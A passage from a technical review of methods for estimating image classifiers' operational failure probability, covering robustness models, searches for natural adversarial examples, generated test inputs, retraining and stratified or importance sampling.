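For cell C, the variance of the local failure probability is $0.3 \times 0.7 / 999 = 0.00021$. The cell's contribution to the variance is therefore

$$0.3^2 \times 0.01^2 + 0.05^2 \times 0.00021 + 0.00021 \times 0.01^2 = 0.0000095$$

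The standard deviation of the estimated pmi is $\sqrt{0.0000121} = 0.0035$, and the upper bound is $0.0214 + 1.96 \times 0.0035 = 0.028$.

Nearly three quarters of the variance comes from uncertainty about the share of inputs that fall in cell C. Running more images through the classifier would therefore help little. Even with unlimited tests in every cell, the standard deviation would fall only from 0.0035 to 0.0031. The tester would do better to collect more usage data to estimate C's share.

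### Six assumptions

Zhao and colleagues list six assumptions behind their estimates.

| Assumption | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| The dataset is a random sample from the operational profile. | Developers usually balance training data across classes. |
| True classes lie a minimum distance apart, and the data reveal this distance. | The estimated distance shrinks as data accumulate. |
| All inputs in a small enough cell have the same true label. | Some small differences, such as a faint crack, change the true label. |
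| The classifier does better than random guessing in every cell. | A classifier can be wrong about nearly everything in some regions. |
| Inputs have a uniform distribution within each cell. | Blur, dimming and other natural changes have a structure. |
| All the shares and failure probabilities are independent. | Estimates for neighbouring cells come from the same data. |

The assumption about random guessing is the most worrying, because it can hide the worst failures. Suppose an empty cell contains pictures of a 9, and the classifier calls 90% of them a 4. The vote sets the true label to 4, so the estimated failure probability is 0.1 when it should be at least 0.9. With two classes, a vote can never give a failure probability above 0.5. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest finding such regions by other means or paying people to label them.

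With more than two classes, the assumption is too weak even if it holds. If a classifier with ten labels is right 20% of the time in a cell, it does twice as well as random guessing. But if it gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, that answer wins the vote.

Zhao and colleagues also concede that independence is hard to justify, and say they assume it mainly to keep the mathematics tractable. Their density estimate for the unit square spreads each data point over many cells, so the errors in neighbouring shares rise and fall together. If the errors in a hundred equally important cells always move together, the true standard deviation of their sum is ten times what the formula gives. The shares also have to add up to 1, which reduces the standard deviation, but only very slightly in the three-cell example.

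### Estimates for five datasets

Zhao and colleagues applied the model to three artificial datasets of points in a unit square and to two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Test error | Average failure probability, all cells weighted equally | Estimated pmi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit square, running example | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 |
| Unit square, sparse data | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 |
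| Unit square, dense data | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 |
| MNIST | 0.0235 | 0.1066 | 0.0365 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0853 | 0.2381 | 0.2344 |

The last two columns show the effect of the profile. In the running example, the classifier fails mostly near the boundary between the classes, where many inputs fall, so weighting by the profile raises the estimate. For MNIST, the weighting lowers the estimate by about two thirds, because the classifier does better on the kinds of digit that are common in the profile.

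The estimated pmi is lower than the test error for the artificial datasets and higher for the images. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to robustness, because their classifiers for points in a square cope well with small changes and their image classifiers do not. This explanation is convincing for the images, since the ordinary test uses clean pictures and the model adds many noisy versions that the classifier often gets wrong.

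The low estimates for the artificial datasets are harder to accept. If the test points come from the operational profile, the test error is an unbiased estimate of the pmi, so a correct model's estimate should differ from it only by chance. In the running example, the model's estimate is about a quarter of the test error. Voting probably explains part of this gap, since it counts the classifier's usual answer in every empty cell as correct. The known labels also appear to come from the training set, where the classifier's error is only 0.0005.

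The upper bounds that Zhao and colleagues report for the artificial datasets are unreliable. Each equals the estimated pmi plus 1.96 times the number in the variance column, although the formula requires the square root of the variance. Dong and colleagues repeat these numbers. Either the column contains standard deviations or the bounds are too low. If it does contain variances, the upper bound for the running example should be about 0.009, nearly twice the estimate.

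The image results have no bounds because Zhao and colleagues left out the variance. They compressed the images into a latent space of 8 dimensions for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, divided that space into cells, and tested only the cells with the highest estimated probability, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. If each of the 8 latent numbers for MNIST spans 6 units and the cells are 0.1 wide, there are $60^8$ cells, or about 170 trillion, so they would have tested one in a billion.

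Testing so few cells is acceptable if they cover nearly all of the profile. Zhao and colleagues suggest, for example, testing enough cells to cover 99% of it and assuming that the classifier always fails in the rest. This adds 0.01 to the estimate, which makes little difference to the 0.234 for CIFAR-10. For a classifier with a true pmi of 0.0001, the estimate would be about a hundred times too high. Zhao and colleagues report how many cells they tested, but not how much of the profile these cells cover.

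### A revised method for images

Dong and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked cells with a random sample of norm balls around known images. If $w_i$ is the estimated profile density at ball $i$, and the tester samples $k$ balls, the estimate is

$$E[\lambda] = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, E[\lambda_i]}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}$$

This version does give a variance, which depends on how much the failure probabilities differ between the sampled balls. It requires a seventh assumption, that the errors in the individual densities and failure probabilities are negligible by comparison.

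| Classifier | Test error | Estimated pmi |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.0235 | 0.00047 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.0212 | 0.00018 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.0854 | 0.3152 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.1628 | 0.0968 |

For MNIST with ordinary training, the estimate is 77 times lower than the earlier one, although the test error is the same. The earlier estimate was above the test error, and this one is far below it. The true reliability of such similar classifiers can't differ this much, so at least one of the two estimates must be badly wrong.

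One likely reason is that the revised formula counts the profile twice. If the known images are already a random sample from the profile, as the model assumes, common kinds of image already appear more often among the sampled balls. Multiplying by the density then gives them extra weight a second time. Suppose 90% of the inputs are easy, with a failure probability of 0.001, and 10% are hard, with a failure probability of 0.1. The true pmi is 0.0109. If the two kinds occupy equally large regions, the densities are in the ratio 9 to 1, and the formula gives

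$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1} = 0.0022$$

This is only a fifth of the correct value. A plain average over the sampled balls would give 0.0109. Zhao and colleagues mention a plain average over the test set as an over-simplified version of their model. That average is right only if the test set follows the profile, but in that case it is the better choice.

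The choice of seeds probably also lowers the MNIST estimate. Dong and colleagues used 70,000 balls, which is the number of images in all of MNIST, including the 60,000 used to train the classifier.

The CIFAR-10 results show that the assumption of uniform noise within each region can determine which classifier a developer releases. Adversarial training nearly doubles the test error but cuts the estimated pmi by more than two thirds. A developer who looked only at test error would therefore keep the ordinary classifier, while one who relied on the estimated pmi would replace it. Adversarial training helps if the pictures that cameras produce in use contain as much random noise as the test added, but it makes the classifier worse if they are nearly as clean as the test images.

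### When nobody knows the local distribution

Most researchers who estimate local probabilistic robustness choose a simple distribution for the noise, usually uniform or Gaussian. Real variation is more complicated. Wang and colleagues note that sensor noise can be stronger in the dark parts of an image, that motion blur depends on how fast an object moves, and that temperature drift affects all of a camera's pictures alike. An assessor is supposed to justify the distribution for each application, but Wang and colleagues think this is often infeasible.

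Their alternative, non-parametric probabilistic robustness, is the lowest robustness under any distribution in a permitted set $P$:

$$R_{\min}(x, y) = \inf_{\omega \in P}\; \Pr_{\varepsilon \sim \omega}\big[\,M(x + \varepsilon) = y\,\big]$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the random change to the seed $x$, and $\omega$ is its distribution. The result depends heavily on the choice of $P$. Suppose the only variation is a brightness change of up to 20 levels either way, and the classifier fails when a picture gets more than 15 levels brighter.

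| Permitted distributions | Worst failure probability |
|---|---|
| Only the uniform distribution | 12.5% |
| Any distribution whose density is at most twice the uniform density | 25% |
| Any distribution at all | 100% |

If the distribution is unrestricted, the worst one puts all its probability on failing pictures whenever any exist, so the measure again shows only whether any picture fails. Wang and colleagues prove this in general, and also prove that for any other permitted set of distributions that includes the assumed one, the result lies between worst-case robustness and robustness under the assumed distribution.

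A cap on the local density bounds the pmi. If no local density exceeds twice the uniform density, each cell's failure probability can at most double, and so can the pmi. The estimate in the three-cell example would rise from 0.0214 to at most 0.0428. An assessor might be able to justify such a cap for one or two physical quantities, such as brightness. It makes no sense for 3,072 separate pixel values, because narrowing the uniform noise to 99% of each pixel's original range already makes the density $10^{13}$ times as high.

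Wang and colleagues therefore use a neural network to search for a harmful noise distribution. The network models the noise as a mixture of Gaussdistributions, which can depend on the image, its label, both or neither. A program draws small noise patterns from this mixture, enlarges them smoothly to the size of the image and limits how much they can change each pixel. Training adjusts the mixture to reduce the classifier's margin for the correct label. After training, the tester draws fresh noise from the mixture, adds it to test images and counts the failures.

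They compared this learned noise with uniform noise and a gradient attack, using ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The learned noise in this comparison depends on both the image and its label. The table gives failure rates for images that the classifier labels correctly without noise.

| Largest change to a pixel value | Uniform noise | Learned noise | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 levels | 0.3% | 3.2% | 65.1% |
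| 8 levels | 0.7% | 9.0% | 93.7% |
| 16 levels | 2.7% | 23.7% | 99.95% |

The learned noise causes roughly 9 to 13 times as many failures as uniform noise with the same limit. A claim that relies on uniform noise could therefore be much too optimistic, even if the assessor knows exactly how large the changes can be.

But the learned noise does not provide a guaranteed upper limit on risk, because the search can miss more harmful distributions, as it did here. At 16 levels, noise that could depend on the image caused failures 16% of the time, while noise that could not depend on it caused them 27% of the time. The distributions allowed to depend on the image include those that don't, so their worst case must cause failures at least 27% of the time. The search therefore fell short by at least 11 percentage points. Wang and colleagues prove that their training procedure converges, but it can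 converge to noise that is not the most harmful.

The learned noise can also be too pessimistic. It was optimized to make this classifier fail, without using measurements of real sensors, so perhaps no camera will ever produce it. An assessor could get a more relevant answer by measuring how the cameras vary and searching only distributions that fit the measurements.

To turn these results into a failure probability, the assessor also has to count the images that the classifier gets wrong without noise. ResNet18 labels 87.7% of the clean test images correctly, and 76.3% of those stay correct under the learned noise in the main comparison at 16 levels. If the images it gets wrong without noise also stay wrong with noise, the overall failure probability is $1 - 0.877 \times 0.763 = 33\%$. It is 15% with uniform noise and 12% without noise. These figures estimate the pmi only if the test set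 follows the operational profile.

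## How to search for operational adversarial examples

A tester can also use the operational profile to decide where to look for failures. Sampling from the profile finds failures slowly, and a gradient attack ignores the profile. Zhao and colleagues proposed a compromise, a loop with five steps:

1. Learn the operational profile and build a dataset that follows it.
2. Choose seeds from this dataset, favouring those that are common in use and likely to have failures nearby.
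3. Search around each seed for failures that look natural.
4. Retrain the classifier on the failures.
5. Estimate the reliability of the retrained classifier, and use the result to adjust steps 2 and 3.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the classifier is reliable enough. The search is still debug testing, so step 5 needs a separate estimate of the pmi.

Huang and colleagues, who include three of the five people behind the proposal, later built much of this loop. Their method, hierarchical distribution-aware testing, chooses seeds guided by an estimated density over compressed images, then searches the norm ball around each seed guided by a measure of image similarity. They retrain with an existing technique and leave it to future work to join detection, repair and assessment into one loop.

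### Choosing seeds that are common and weak

A good seed has many users sending similar inputs and a classifier that fails easily nearby. The density estimate covers the first requirement. Measuring the second directly would mean running thousands of variations of every candidate seed, which would use up the budget before the search began. Huang and colleagues therefore predict weakness from the seed alone. They offer two scores:

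$$S_{\text{grad}}(x) = \max_j \left|\frac{\partial s(x)}{\partial x_j}\right| \qquad\qquad S_{\text{sep}}(x) = \min_{\hat{x}:\,\hat{y}\neq y}\; \max_i \big|f_i(x) - f_i(\hat{x})\big|$$

- $f_i(x)$ is the classifier's output for label $i$.
- $s(x)$ is, as in multilevel splitting, the highest output for a wrong label minus the output for the right one.
- $S_{\text{grad}}$, the gradient score, is the largest effect that changing a single pixel value slightly would have on $s$. A high score suggests a weak seed.
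- $S_{\text{sep}}$, the separation score, compares the outputs for the seed with those for every image $\hat{x}$ that has a different true label $\hat{y}$, and keeps the smallest difference. A low score suggests a weak seed.

Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a cat the outputs 0.55 for cat, 0.40 for dog and 0.05 for horse. If the closest picture of another animal gets 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, the separation score is 0.10. A clearer cat picture with outputs of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 is 0.53 away from that other animal's picture, so it is probably a more robust seed. The separation score needs only the classifier's outputs, while the gradient score needs access to its weights.

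To check the scores, Huang and colleagues estimated the local failure probability around 1,000 random test images from each dataset and correlated it with each score. The table gives the size of each correlation, averaged over ten classifiers.

| Dataset | Gradient score | Separation score |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| SVHN | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
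| CelebA | 0.64 | 0.73 |

Squaring these figures shows that the scores account for between about a third and three fifths of the variation in weakness. The scores are useful because they take almost no compute, though they will misjudge many individual seeds. Huang and colleagues used the separation score in their later experiments because it did significantly better on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, although the gradient score did significantly better on MNIST.

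The method ranks seeds by putting density and predicted weakness on the same scale and multiplying them, then keeps the seeds with the highest products. The product is modelled on a term in the pmi formula, where each cell contributes its share of use multiplied by its local failure probability. But the two match only loosely, because local failure probabilities range over many powers of ten and the scores don't. Suppose seed A has a density of 0.9 and a weakness score of 0.5, while seed B has 0.5 and 0.8. A ranks first, with a product of 0.45 against 0.40. But if those weakness scores correspond to failure probabilities of $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-2}$, B's neighbourhood causes over five thousand times as many failures in use as A's.

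The ranking still does much better than choosing at random. On MNIST, the selected seeds had about nine times the average density of random ones. Two earlier test-prioritization methods, which look for images the classifier is likely to mislabel, chose seeds with about half the density of random ones. The selected seeds were also much weaker. Huang and colleagues report average logarithms of the local failure probability, which correspond to the following typical values if the logarithms are natural.

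| Dataset | Local failure probability, random seeds | Local failure probability, selected seeds |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | $10^{-28}$ | $2 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| Fashion-MNIST | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.29 |
| SVHN | $7 \times 10^{-24}$ | 0.0003 |
| CIFAR-10 | $10^{-6}$ | 0.08 |
| CelebA | $2 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0.20 |

These figures assume uniform noise inside the norm ball. Even for a typical selected seed on MNIST, the model fails on only about one in four billion random variations. Inputs near such a seed are common in use, but failures among them are so rare that users will hardly ever meet one unless real variation is far more harmful than random noise. On Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, the model fails on between 8% and 29% of the variations. If cameras in use produce noise of that size, these failures could easily be operational, and a tester could find one by trying about a dozen random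 variations.

### Alternating between failure and naturalness

The next task is to find a failing image near each seed that still looks natural. A gradient attack usually changes nearly every pixel value by as much as the norm ball allows, which can leave visible speckle. Huang and colleagues instead use a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate images, combines the better ones and makes random changes. It uses two objectives:

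$$F_1(x') = s(x') \qquad\text{and}\qquad F_2(x') = s(x') + \alpha\, Q(x, x')$$

$F_1$ rewards only failure, while $F_2$ also rewards $Q$, which measures how closely the candidate $x'$ resembles the seed $x$. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much $Q$ counts. In the main experiments, $Q$ is based on the mean squared difference between the pixel values of $x$ and $x'$.

Using $F_2$ from the beginning can prevent the search from finding any failure, because the image that most resembles the seed is the seed itself, which the classifier gets right. Suppose the seed has an $s$ of $-0.1$ and no distortion, so its $F_2$ is $-0.1$. A failing variation has an $s$ of $0.2$ but loses $0.5$ for distortion, so its $F_2$ is $-0.3$. The combined objective prefers the seed. The algorithm therefore switches between the objectives:

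1. Create 1,000 candidates by adding uniform noise to the seed. All of them stay within a norm ball small enough, according to the r-separation of the dataset, for the seed's label to apply.
2. Calculate $F_1$ and $F_2$ for every candidate.
3. If the classifier still labels most candidates correctly, pick parents according to $F_1$. Otherwise, pick them according to $F_2$. In both cases, a candidate with a higher score has a higher chance of becoming a parent.
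4. Combine the parents in pairs. Each pair swaps a random half of its pixel values, which produces two children.
5. Change a few of the children's pixel values at random without leaving the norm ball.
6. Form the next population from the children and their parents, and return to step 2.
7. Stop when the best $F_2$ no longer improves, or after 500 rounds, and return the candidates with the highest $F_2$.

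If improving the images makes most of them stop failing, step 3 switches back to $F_1$ until most fail again. In a comparison, the share of failing candidates fell to zero under $F_2$ alone as $\alpha$ increased, but stayed at about 60% with the alternating version.

The algorithm needs only the classifier's outputs, so a tester can use it on a product whose weights are secret. However, with a population of 1,000 and a limit of 500 rounds, it can require up to half a million classifications per seed, whereas the gradient attack in the same experiments took ten steps.

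### How much the new method finds

Huang and colleagues trained ten classifiers on each of the five datasets and ran every method from 100 seeds. They compared their method with projected gradient descent and coverage-guided testing, which alters images to activate as many of the network's internal units as possible. They tried each method with random seeds and with seeds chosen by their ranking. The MNIST results show the effects of the choice of method and the choice of seeds. A lower Fréchet distance means the failing images resemble their seeds more closely.

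| Method | Seeds | Seeds yielding a failure | Fréchet distance | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack | random | 42% | 0.705 | 0.04 |
| Gradient attack | selected | 79% | 0.696 | 0.03 |
| Coverage-guided testing | random | 0.02% | 0.802 | 249 |
| Coverage-guided testing | selected | 3% | 0.804 | 81 |
| New method | random | 21% | 0.094 | 74 |
| New method | selected | 68% | 0.042 | 204 |

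From the same seeds, a gradient attack finds more failures than the new method and takes less than a thousandth of the time. The new method's lead over an attack from random seeds, 68% against 42%, comes from its seeds. A tester who can compute gradients and only wants many failures in dense regions would do better to combine the ranking with an ordinary attack.

On the other four datasets, the genetic algorithm and the gradient attack both found failures near at least 98% of the selected seeds, so they barely differ in yield. The genetic algorithm's advantage is that its failures look more realistic. Its Fréchet distance is about 17 times lower than the attack's on MNIST, and it is also lower on every other dataset.

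That comparison somewhat favours the new method, which is designed to stay close to the seed, whereas projected gradient descent only keeps the change within a limit. A fairer comparison would use an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes a failure, such as the one Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2017. Huang and colleagues also define image quality entirely by standard formulas, so their results don't show whether people would find the images more natural.

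Seed choice also complicates the results for classifiers with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the new method found failures near 87% of its seeds, compared with 42% for AutoAttack. But the new method started from selected seeds, while the attacks' seeds had densities as low as those of random seeds. AutoAttack is normally very good at finding failures inside a norm ball, so its weaker seeds probably explain most of the gap. The results may also contain a copying error, because a one-step attack and the ten-step attack have the same yield and Fréchet distance to the last digit on these CIFAR-10 classifiers.

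### Filtering out unlikely tests

A simpler way to use a density model is to reject tests that look unlike the training data. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, trained a variational autoencoder on the same data as the classifier and used it to score each test image. They set the threshold for a valid image at the score that best separated the training domain from an unrelated one, such as handwritten digits from pictures of clothing. By this standard, 42% of the tests from three existing tools were invalid on average, and one of the tools produced no valid tests.

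Dola and colleagues then added the density score to the objective of DeepXplore, one of these tools, so that gradient steps moved towards images that were both plausible and misclassified. From the same 200 seeds, the modified tool found 5.6 times as many valid failures on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on SVHN. The average time per valid failure fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7.

Which tests count as valid depends heavily on the density model. For three MNIST classifiers, the autoencoder rejected between 36% and 46% of the tests generated by the tool DLFuzz, and for a fourth it rejected less than 1%. A different kind of generative model rejected all of DLFuzz's tests for all four classifiers. Dola and colleagues also avoided testing CIFAR-10 classifiers, because a density model trained on CIFAR-10 can assign higher density to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

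A filter also doesn't separate common images from fairly rare ones. Ranking the images, as Huang and colleagues do, makes better use of the density if the estimate is good.

Huang and colleagues compared their method with this filter and found that only 22.5% of the filter's MNIST failures were valid, against 99.3% of their own. The 22.5% figure is hard to reconcile with the original algorithm, which accepts a test only if its score passes the threshold. They may have left out the final check or scored the results with a different density model, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the filter works when used as intended.

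### Generated images and their labels

A tester can generate new images from a latent space instead of altering existing ones. In *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers*, Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020) trained variational autoencoders that take a label and a latent vector as input. The program picks a label such as "7" and a latent vector, then decodes them into an image that should show a 7. If the classifier gives a different answer, the program records a failure. The image can differ from every training image in slant, thickness and style, which a search in a small norm ball would never achieve.

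But the decoder sometimes generates the wrong image. An image meant to be a 4 may look like a 9, in which case a classifier that labels it "9" is correct. Byun and colleagues collected 1,000 apparent failures in each of four experiments and had people check them.

| Dataset | How the program chose latent vectors | Images generated | Genuine failures out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | search for uncertain answers | 3,324 | 310 |
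| MNIST | at random | 300,256 | 663 |
| Fashion-MNIST | search for uncertain answers | 3,617 | 542 |
| Fashion-MNIST | at random | 12,128 | 687 |

Between 31% and 69% of the apparent failures were false alarms. The search made the problem worse because many of the images a classifier is least certain about are also ambiguous to people. These false alarms do more harm in retraining than in a list of failures, because the developer would be teaching the classifier, for example, to call a 9 a 4. People took about two seconds to check an image, so checking 1,000 apparent failures would take roughly half an hour, which seems well worth the effort.

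In the random runs on MNIST, there were 663 genuine failures among 300,256 generated images (0.22%), compared with an error rate of 0.85% on real validation images. On Fashion-MNIST, the rates were 5.7% and 7.3%. The generated images seem to have been easier than real ones, but people checked only the apparent failures, so they would have missed cases where the classifier agreed with a wrong label. A low failure rate on generated images is therefore weak evidence of reliability.

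Other tools have the same problem with labels. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, examined five test generators with 220 human assessors. They counted an image as valid if a person could confidently give it some label from the task. Automated checks accepted 84% of the generated images, but the original label was not always still correct. The automated checks matched the human judgments 78% of the time, so they can reduce the human work but not replace it.

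When Huang and colleagues sampled failures from the latent space of their own autoencoder, the images could not safely be assumed to keep their seeds' labels. The MNIST failures were on average 0.56 of the brightness range away from their seeds, more than five times the radius of 0.1 that they considered safe for the label. One image that started as a 7 looked like a 1. Their own search avoids most such errors by staying inside a small norm ball, but a tester who needs larger changes also needs someone to check the labels.

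### Diffusion models and disagreement between classifiers

Autoencoders also work poorly on complicated images. Byun and colleagues left CIFAR-10 out of their main results because their generator's images were too blurry. Diffusion models produce much sharper images. They learn to turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps, and some, such as Stable Diffusion, can generate an image from a written description.

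*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola et al., 2024) compared diffusion models with two older kinds of generator on five classification tasks. The same genetic search changed each generator's latent vector until the classifier failed, and 364 human assessors judged the results. The older generators were good enough for simple pictures such as MNIST digits. Diffusion models did better on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, producing up to 80% more valid failures with the right label.

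Testers can apply a coarse operational profile directly through written descriptions. If snow covers 20% of the road signs a northern fleet encounters, the tester can specify snow in 20% of the descriptions. Without such instructions, the generator produces conditions according to its training data, which may be very different from the conditions the fleet encounters.

Testing two classifiers together avoids part of the label problem. *DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) searches the latent space of a generative adversarial network, an older kind of image generator, for pictures on which two classifiers disagree. If a picture has exactly one correct label, at least one of the classifiers must be wrong, so the tester knows there is an error before anyone labels the picture. The search found four times as many disagreements as an earlier method with the same budget. However,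 two classifiers trained on the same data may share a weakness, and this method can't find inputs on which both give the same wrong answer.

### What retraining on the failures achieves

Finding failures helps users only if the developer can fix them without causing new ones. To test this, Huang and colleagues drew 10,000 seeds from their estimated density and used each method to collect failures around them. They added 500, 5,000 or 50,000 of these failures to the training data and trained the classifiers for ten more passes through it.

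They then generated new failures of the original classifier around the same 10,000 seeds and measured how many the retrained classifier got right, giving more weight to those in dense regions. They call this score empirical global robustness. The original classifier scores zero by construction, so retraining could only leave the score unchanged or raise it. New mistakes on inputs that the original classifier got right don't affect the score, but they can lower test accuracy.

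The table shows both measures for classifiers retrained on the failures the new method found. Before retraining, test accuracy was 98.73% on MNIST and 94.86% on SVHN.

| Dataset | Failures added | New failures now correct | Test accuracy | Break-even share of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 500 | 89.7% | 98.52% | 0.2% |
| MNIST | 5,000 | 96.7% | 98.42% | 0.3% |
| MNIST | 50,000 | 99.1% | 98.21% | 0.5% |
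| SVHN | 500 | 51.2% | 93.86% | 1.9% |
| SVHN | 5,000 | 86.9% | 88.67% | 6.7% |
| SVHN | 50,000 | 91.3% | 80.60% | 13.5% |

The last column is a calculation from the other two measures. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the inputs in use resembles the failures in the score, and the rest resembles the test set. If retraining corrects a fraction $g$ of those failures and lowers test accuracy by $d$, it reduces the pmi only when

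$$q\,g > (1-q)\,d, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q > \frac{d}{g+d}$$

For SVHN with 50,000 added failures, the test error rises from 5.1% to 19.4%. Here $g$ is 0.9126 and $d$ is 0.1426, so the break-even share is 13.5%. If a smaller share of inputs resembles these failures, users would be better off with the original classifier.

Such a large share seems unlikely, because even around a typical selected SVHN seed, only about 0.03% of random variations fail. The average over all seeds could be higher if a few are very weak, and real noise may be more harmful, but 0.03% is far below the necessary share. On MNIST the necessary share is much smaller, but failures are also much rarer.

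The new method compares well with the gradient attack. Retraining on 50,000 failures from the attack reduced test accuracy on SVHN to 63.8% and corrected 70.1% of the new failures used for scoring. The share corrected is biased towards the new method, because Huang and colleagues chose the scoring failures by the same idea of naturalness that guides their search, and placed them around seeds already used in retraining. Test accuracy doesn't have this bias, so the 17-point difference there is good evidence that less distorted failures do less damage as training examples. Coverage-guided testing preserved slightly more accuracy on MNIST, but retraining on its failures corrected a much smaller share of the new ones.

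None of these experiments measured how often a classifier fails in real use. Huang and colleagues estimated the density from training data, so they never carried out the first step of the loop on data from real use. Their high density scores are also largely a result of choosing seeds from high-density regions.

The 2021 proposal had suggested a more relevant measure, the number of test cases a method needs before the classifier reaches a given level of reliability. To apply it, a developer could collect images from use and set some of them aside. The developer would then retrain copies of the same classifier in different ways on equal budgets, for example with failures from the new method, failures from a gradient attack, and ordinary labelled images from use with no search. The pmi of each copy on the images set aside would show which kind of retraining helped users most.

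## Estimating the failure probability from few labelled inputs

To compare retrained classifiers by their pmi, a developer needs true labels for images from operational use, and labelling can be the most expensive part of testing. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) describes a hospital that wants to test an MRI classifier on its own patients' scans before adopting it. Scans are fairly easy to collect, but finding out whether a growth is malignant can take a biopsy, so the hospital has many unlabelled scans and may be able to label only a few hundred.

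Sampling methods can make better use of such a budget, but they estimate the failure rate of the pool, so the pool has to be a random sample of operational use. The pool's size also limits the accuracy of the estimate. In the three-group example, A, B and C make up 90%, 9.9% and 0.1% of use and fail on 0.1%, 2% and 50% of inputs, so the pmi is 0.00338. The failure rate of a random pool of 10,000 inputs would typically differ from this by about 0.0006, and labelling the whole pool would not remove that error.

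### Simple random sampling

The simplest method is to pick $n$ inputs uniformly at random from the pool and divide the number of failures by $n$. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many samples equals the true failure rate. Its variance is $\lambda(1-\lambda)/n$, which is $0.00337/n$ in the example. Reducing the standard error to 0.001, about 30% of the pmi, takes roughly 3,370 labels.

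An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth in every sample. With 200 labels there is a 51% chance of seeing no failures, which makes the estimate zero. Otherwise the estimate is at least 0.005, about one and a half times the true value. In *Operation is the hardest teacher*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021) encountered this problem with a digit classifier whose accuracy was 99.05%. Eighteen of 30 small random samples contained no failures, so each gave an estimated accuracy of 100%.

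### Stratified sampling

A tester who can sort the pool into groups, or strata, can decide how many labels each group gets. If $k_g$ of the $n_g$ labelled inputs from group $g$ are failures, and the group's share of use is $w_g$, the estimate and its variance are

$$\hat{\lambda} = \sum_g w_g \frac{k_g}{n_g} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{Var}[\hat{\lambda}] = \sum_g w_g^2\, \frac{\lambda_g(1-\lambda_g)}{n_g}$$

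For a fixed total number of labels, the variance is lowest when $n_g$ is proportional to $w_g\sqrt{\lambda_g(1-\lambda_g)}$, a rule known as Neyman allocation. The table shows several ways to divide 1,000 labels among the three groups.

| Method | Labels for A | Labels for B | Labels for C | Variance × sample size | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | about 900 | about 99 | about 1 | 0.00337 | 3 |
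| Stratified, in proportion to use | 900 | 99 | 1 | 0.00309 | 3 |
| Stratified, optimal | 664 | 324 | 12 | 0.00183 | 13 |
| Stratified, after a wrong guess about A | 165 | 806 | 29 | 0.00514 | 31 |
| Stratified, mostly C | 100 | 100 | 800 | 0.01001 | 402 |

The optimal allocation needs about 46% fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision. It assigns only 12 labels to C, although half of C's inputs fail, because C makes up so little of the use that an error in its estimated failure rate hardly affects the total. A tester who labels 800 inputs from C finds by far the most failures but gets an estimate with three times the variance of random sampling.

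The optimal allocation depends on the failure rates the tester is trying to measure. In the fourth row, the tester has guessed the failure rates of B and C correctly but thinks A fails once in 100,000 inputs when it actually fails once in 1,000. The resulting estimate is still unbiased, but its variance is about 50% higher than with random sampling.

One remedy is to label a few inputs from each group first, then give each further label to the group where it would reduce the estimated variance most. This can go wrong if the labels from a group include no failures so far. The first 100 labels from A have a 90% chance of including no failures. A's estimated variance would then be zero, and the tester would stop labelling inputs from A even though it makes up 90% of use. The tester can prevent this by assuming a small positive failure rate for every group at the start.

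### Importance sampling and its weights

Importance sampling gives each input $x_i$ in the pool its own selection probability $\pi_i$, which is higher if the input seems likely to fail. If the tester draws $n$ inputs from a pool of $N$, returning each to the pool after drawing it, the estimate is

$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{sample}} \frac{I(x_i)}{N\,\pi_i}$$

where $I$ is the failure indicator, as before. This is the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator. On each draw, a failing input comes up with probability $\pi_i$ and then counts as $1/(N\pi_i)$, so its average contribution is $1/N$, however strongly the tester favours it. Adding up these contributions over all the failing inputs gives the pool's failure rate.

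If the tester draws inputs from the three groups in the optimal proportions, each failure in A counts as 1.35 failures, each one in B as 0.31 and each one in C as 0.09. The tester expects 13 failures in 1,000 draws. Their weights add up to 3.38, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct pmi of 0.00338.

The estimator changes slightly if the tester samples without replacement. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) describes two versions. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator divides each result by the probability that its input appears anywhere in the sample. The Hájek estimator weights the results in the same way, but divides their total by the sum of the weights instead of by a fixed number. This introduces a small bias but can greatly reduce the variance when selection probabilities are very unequal.

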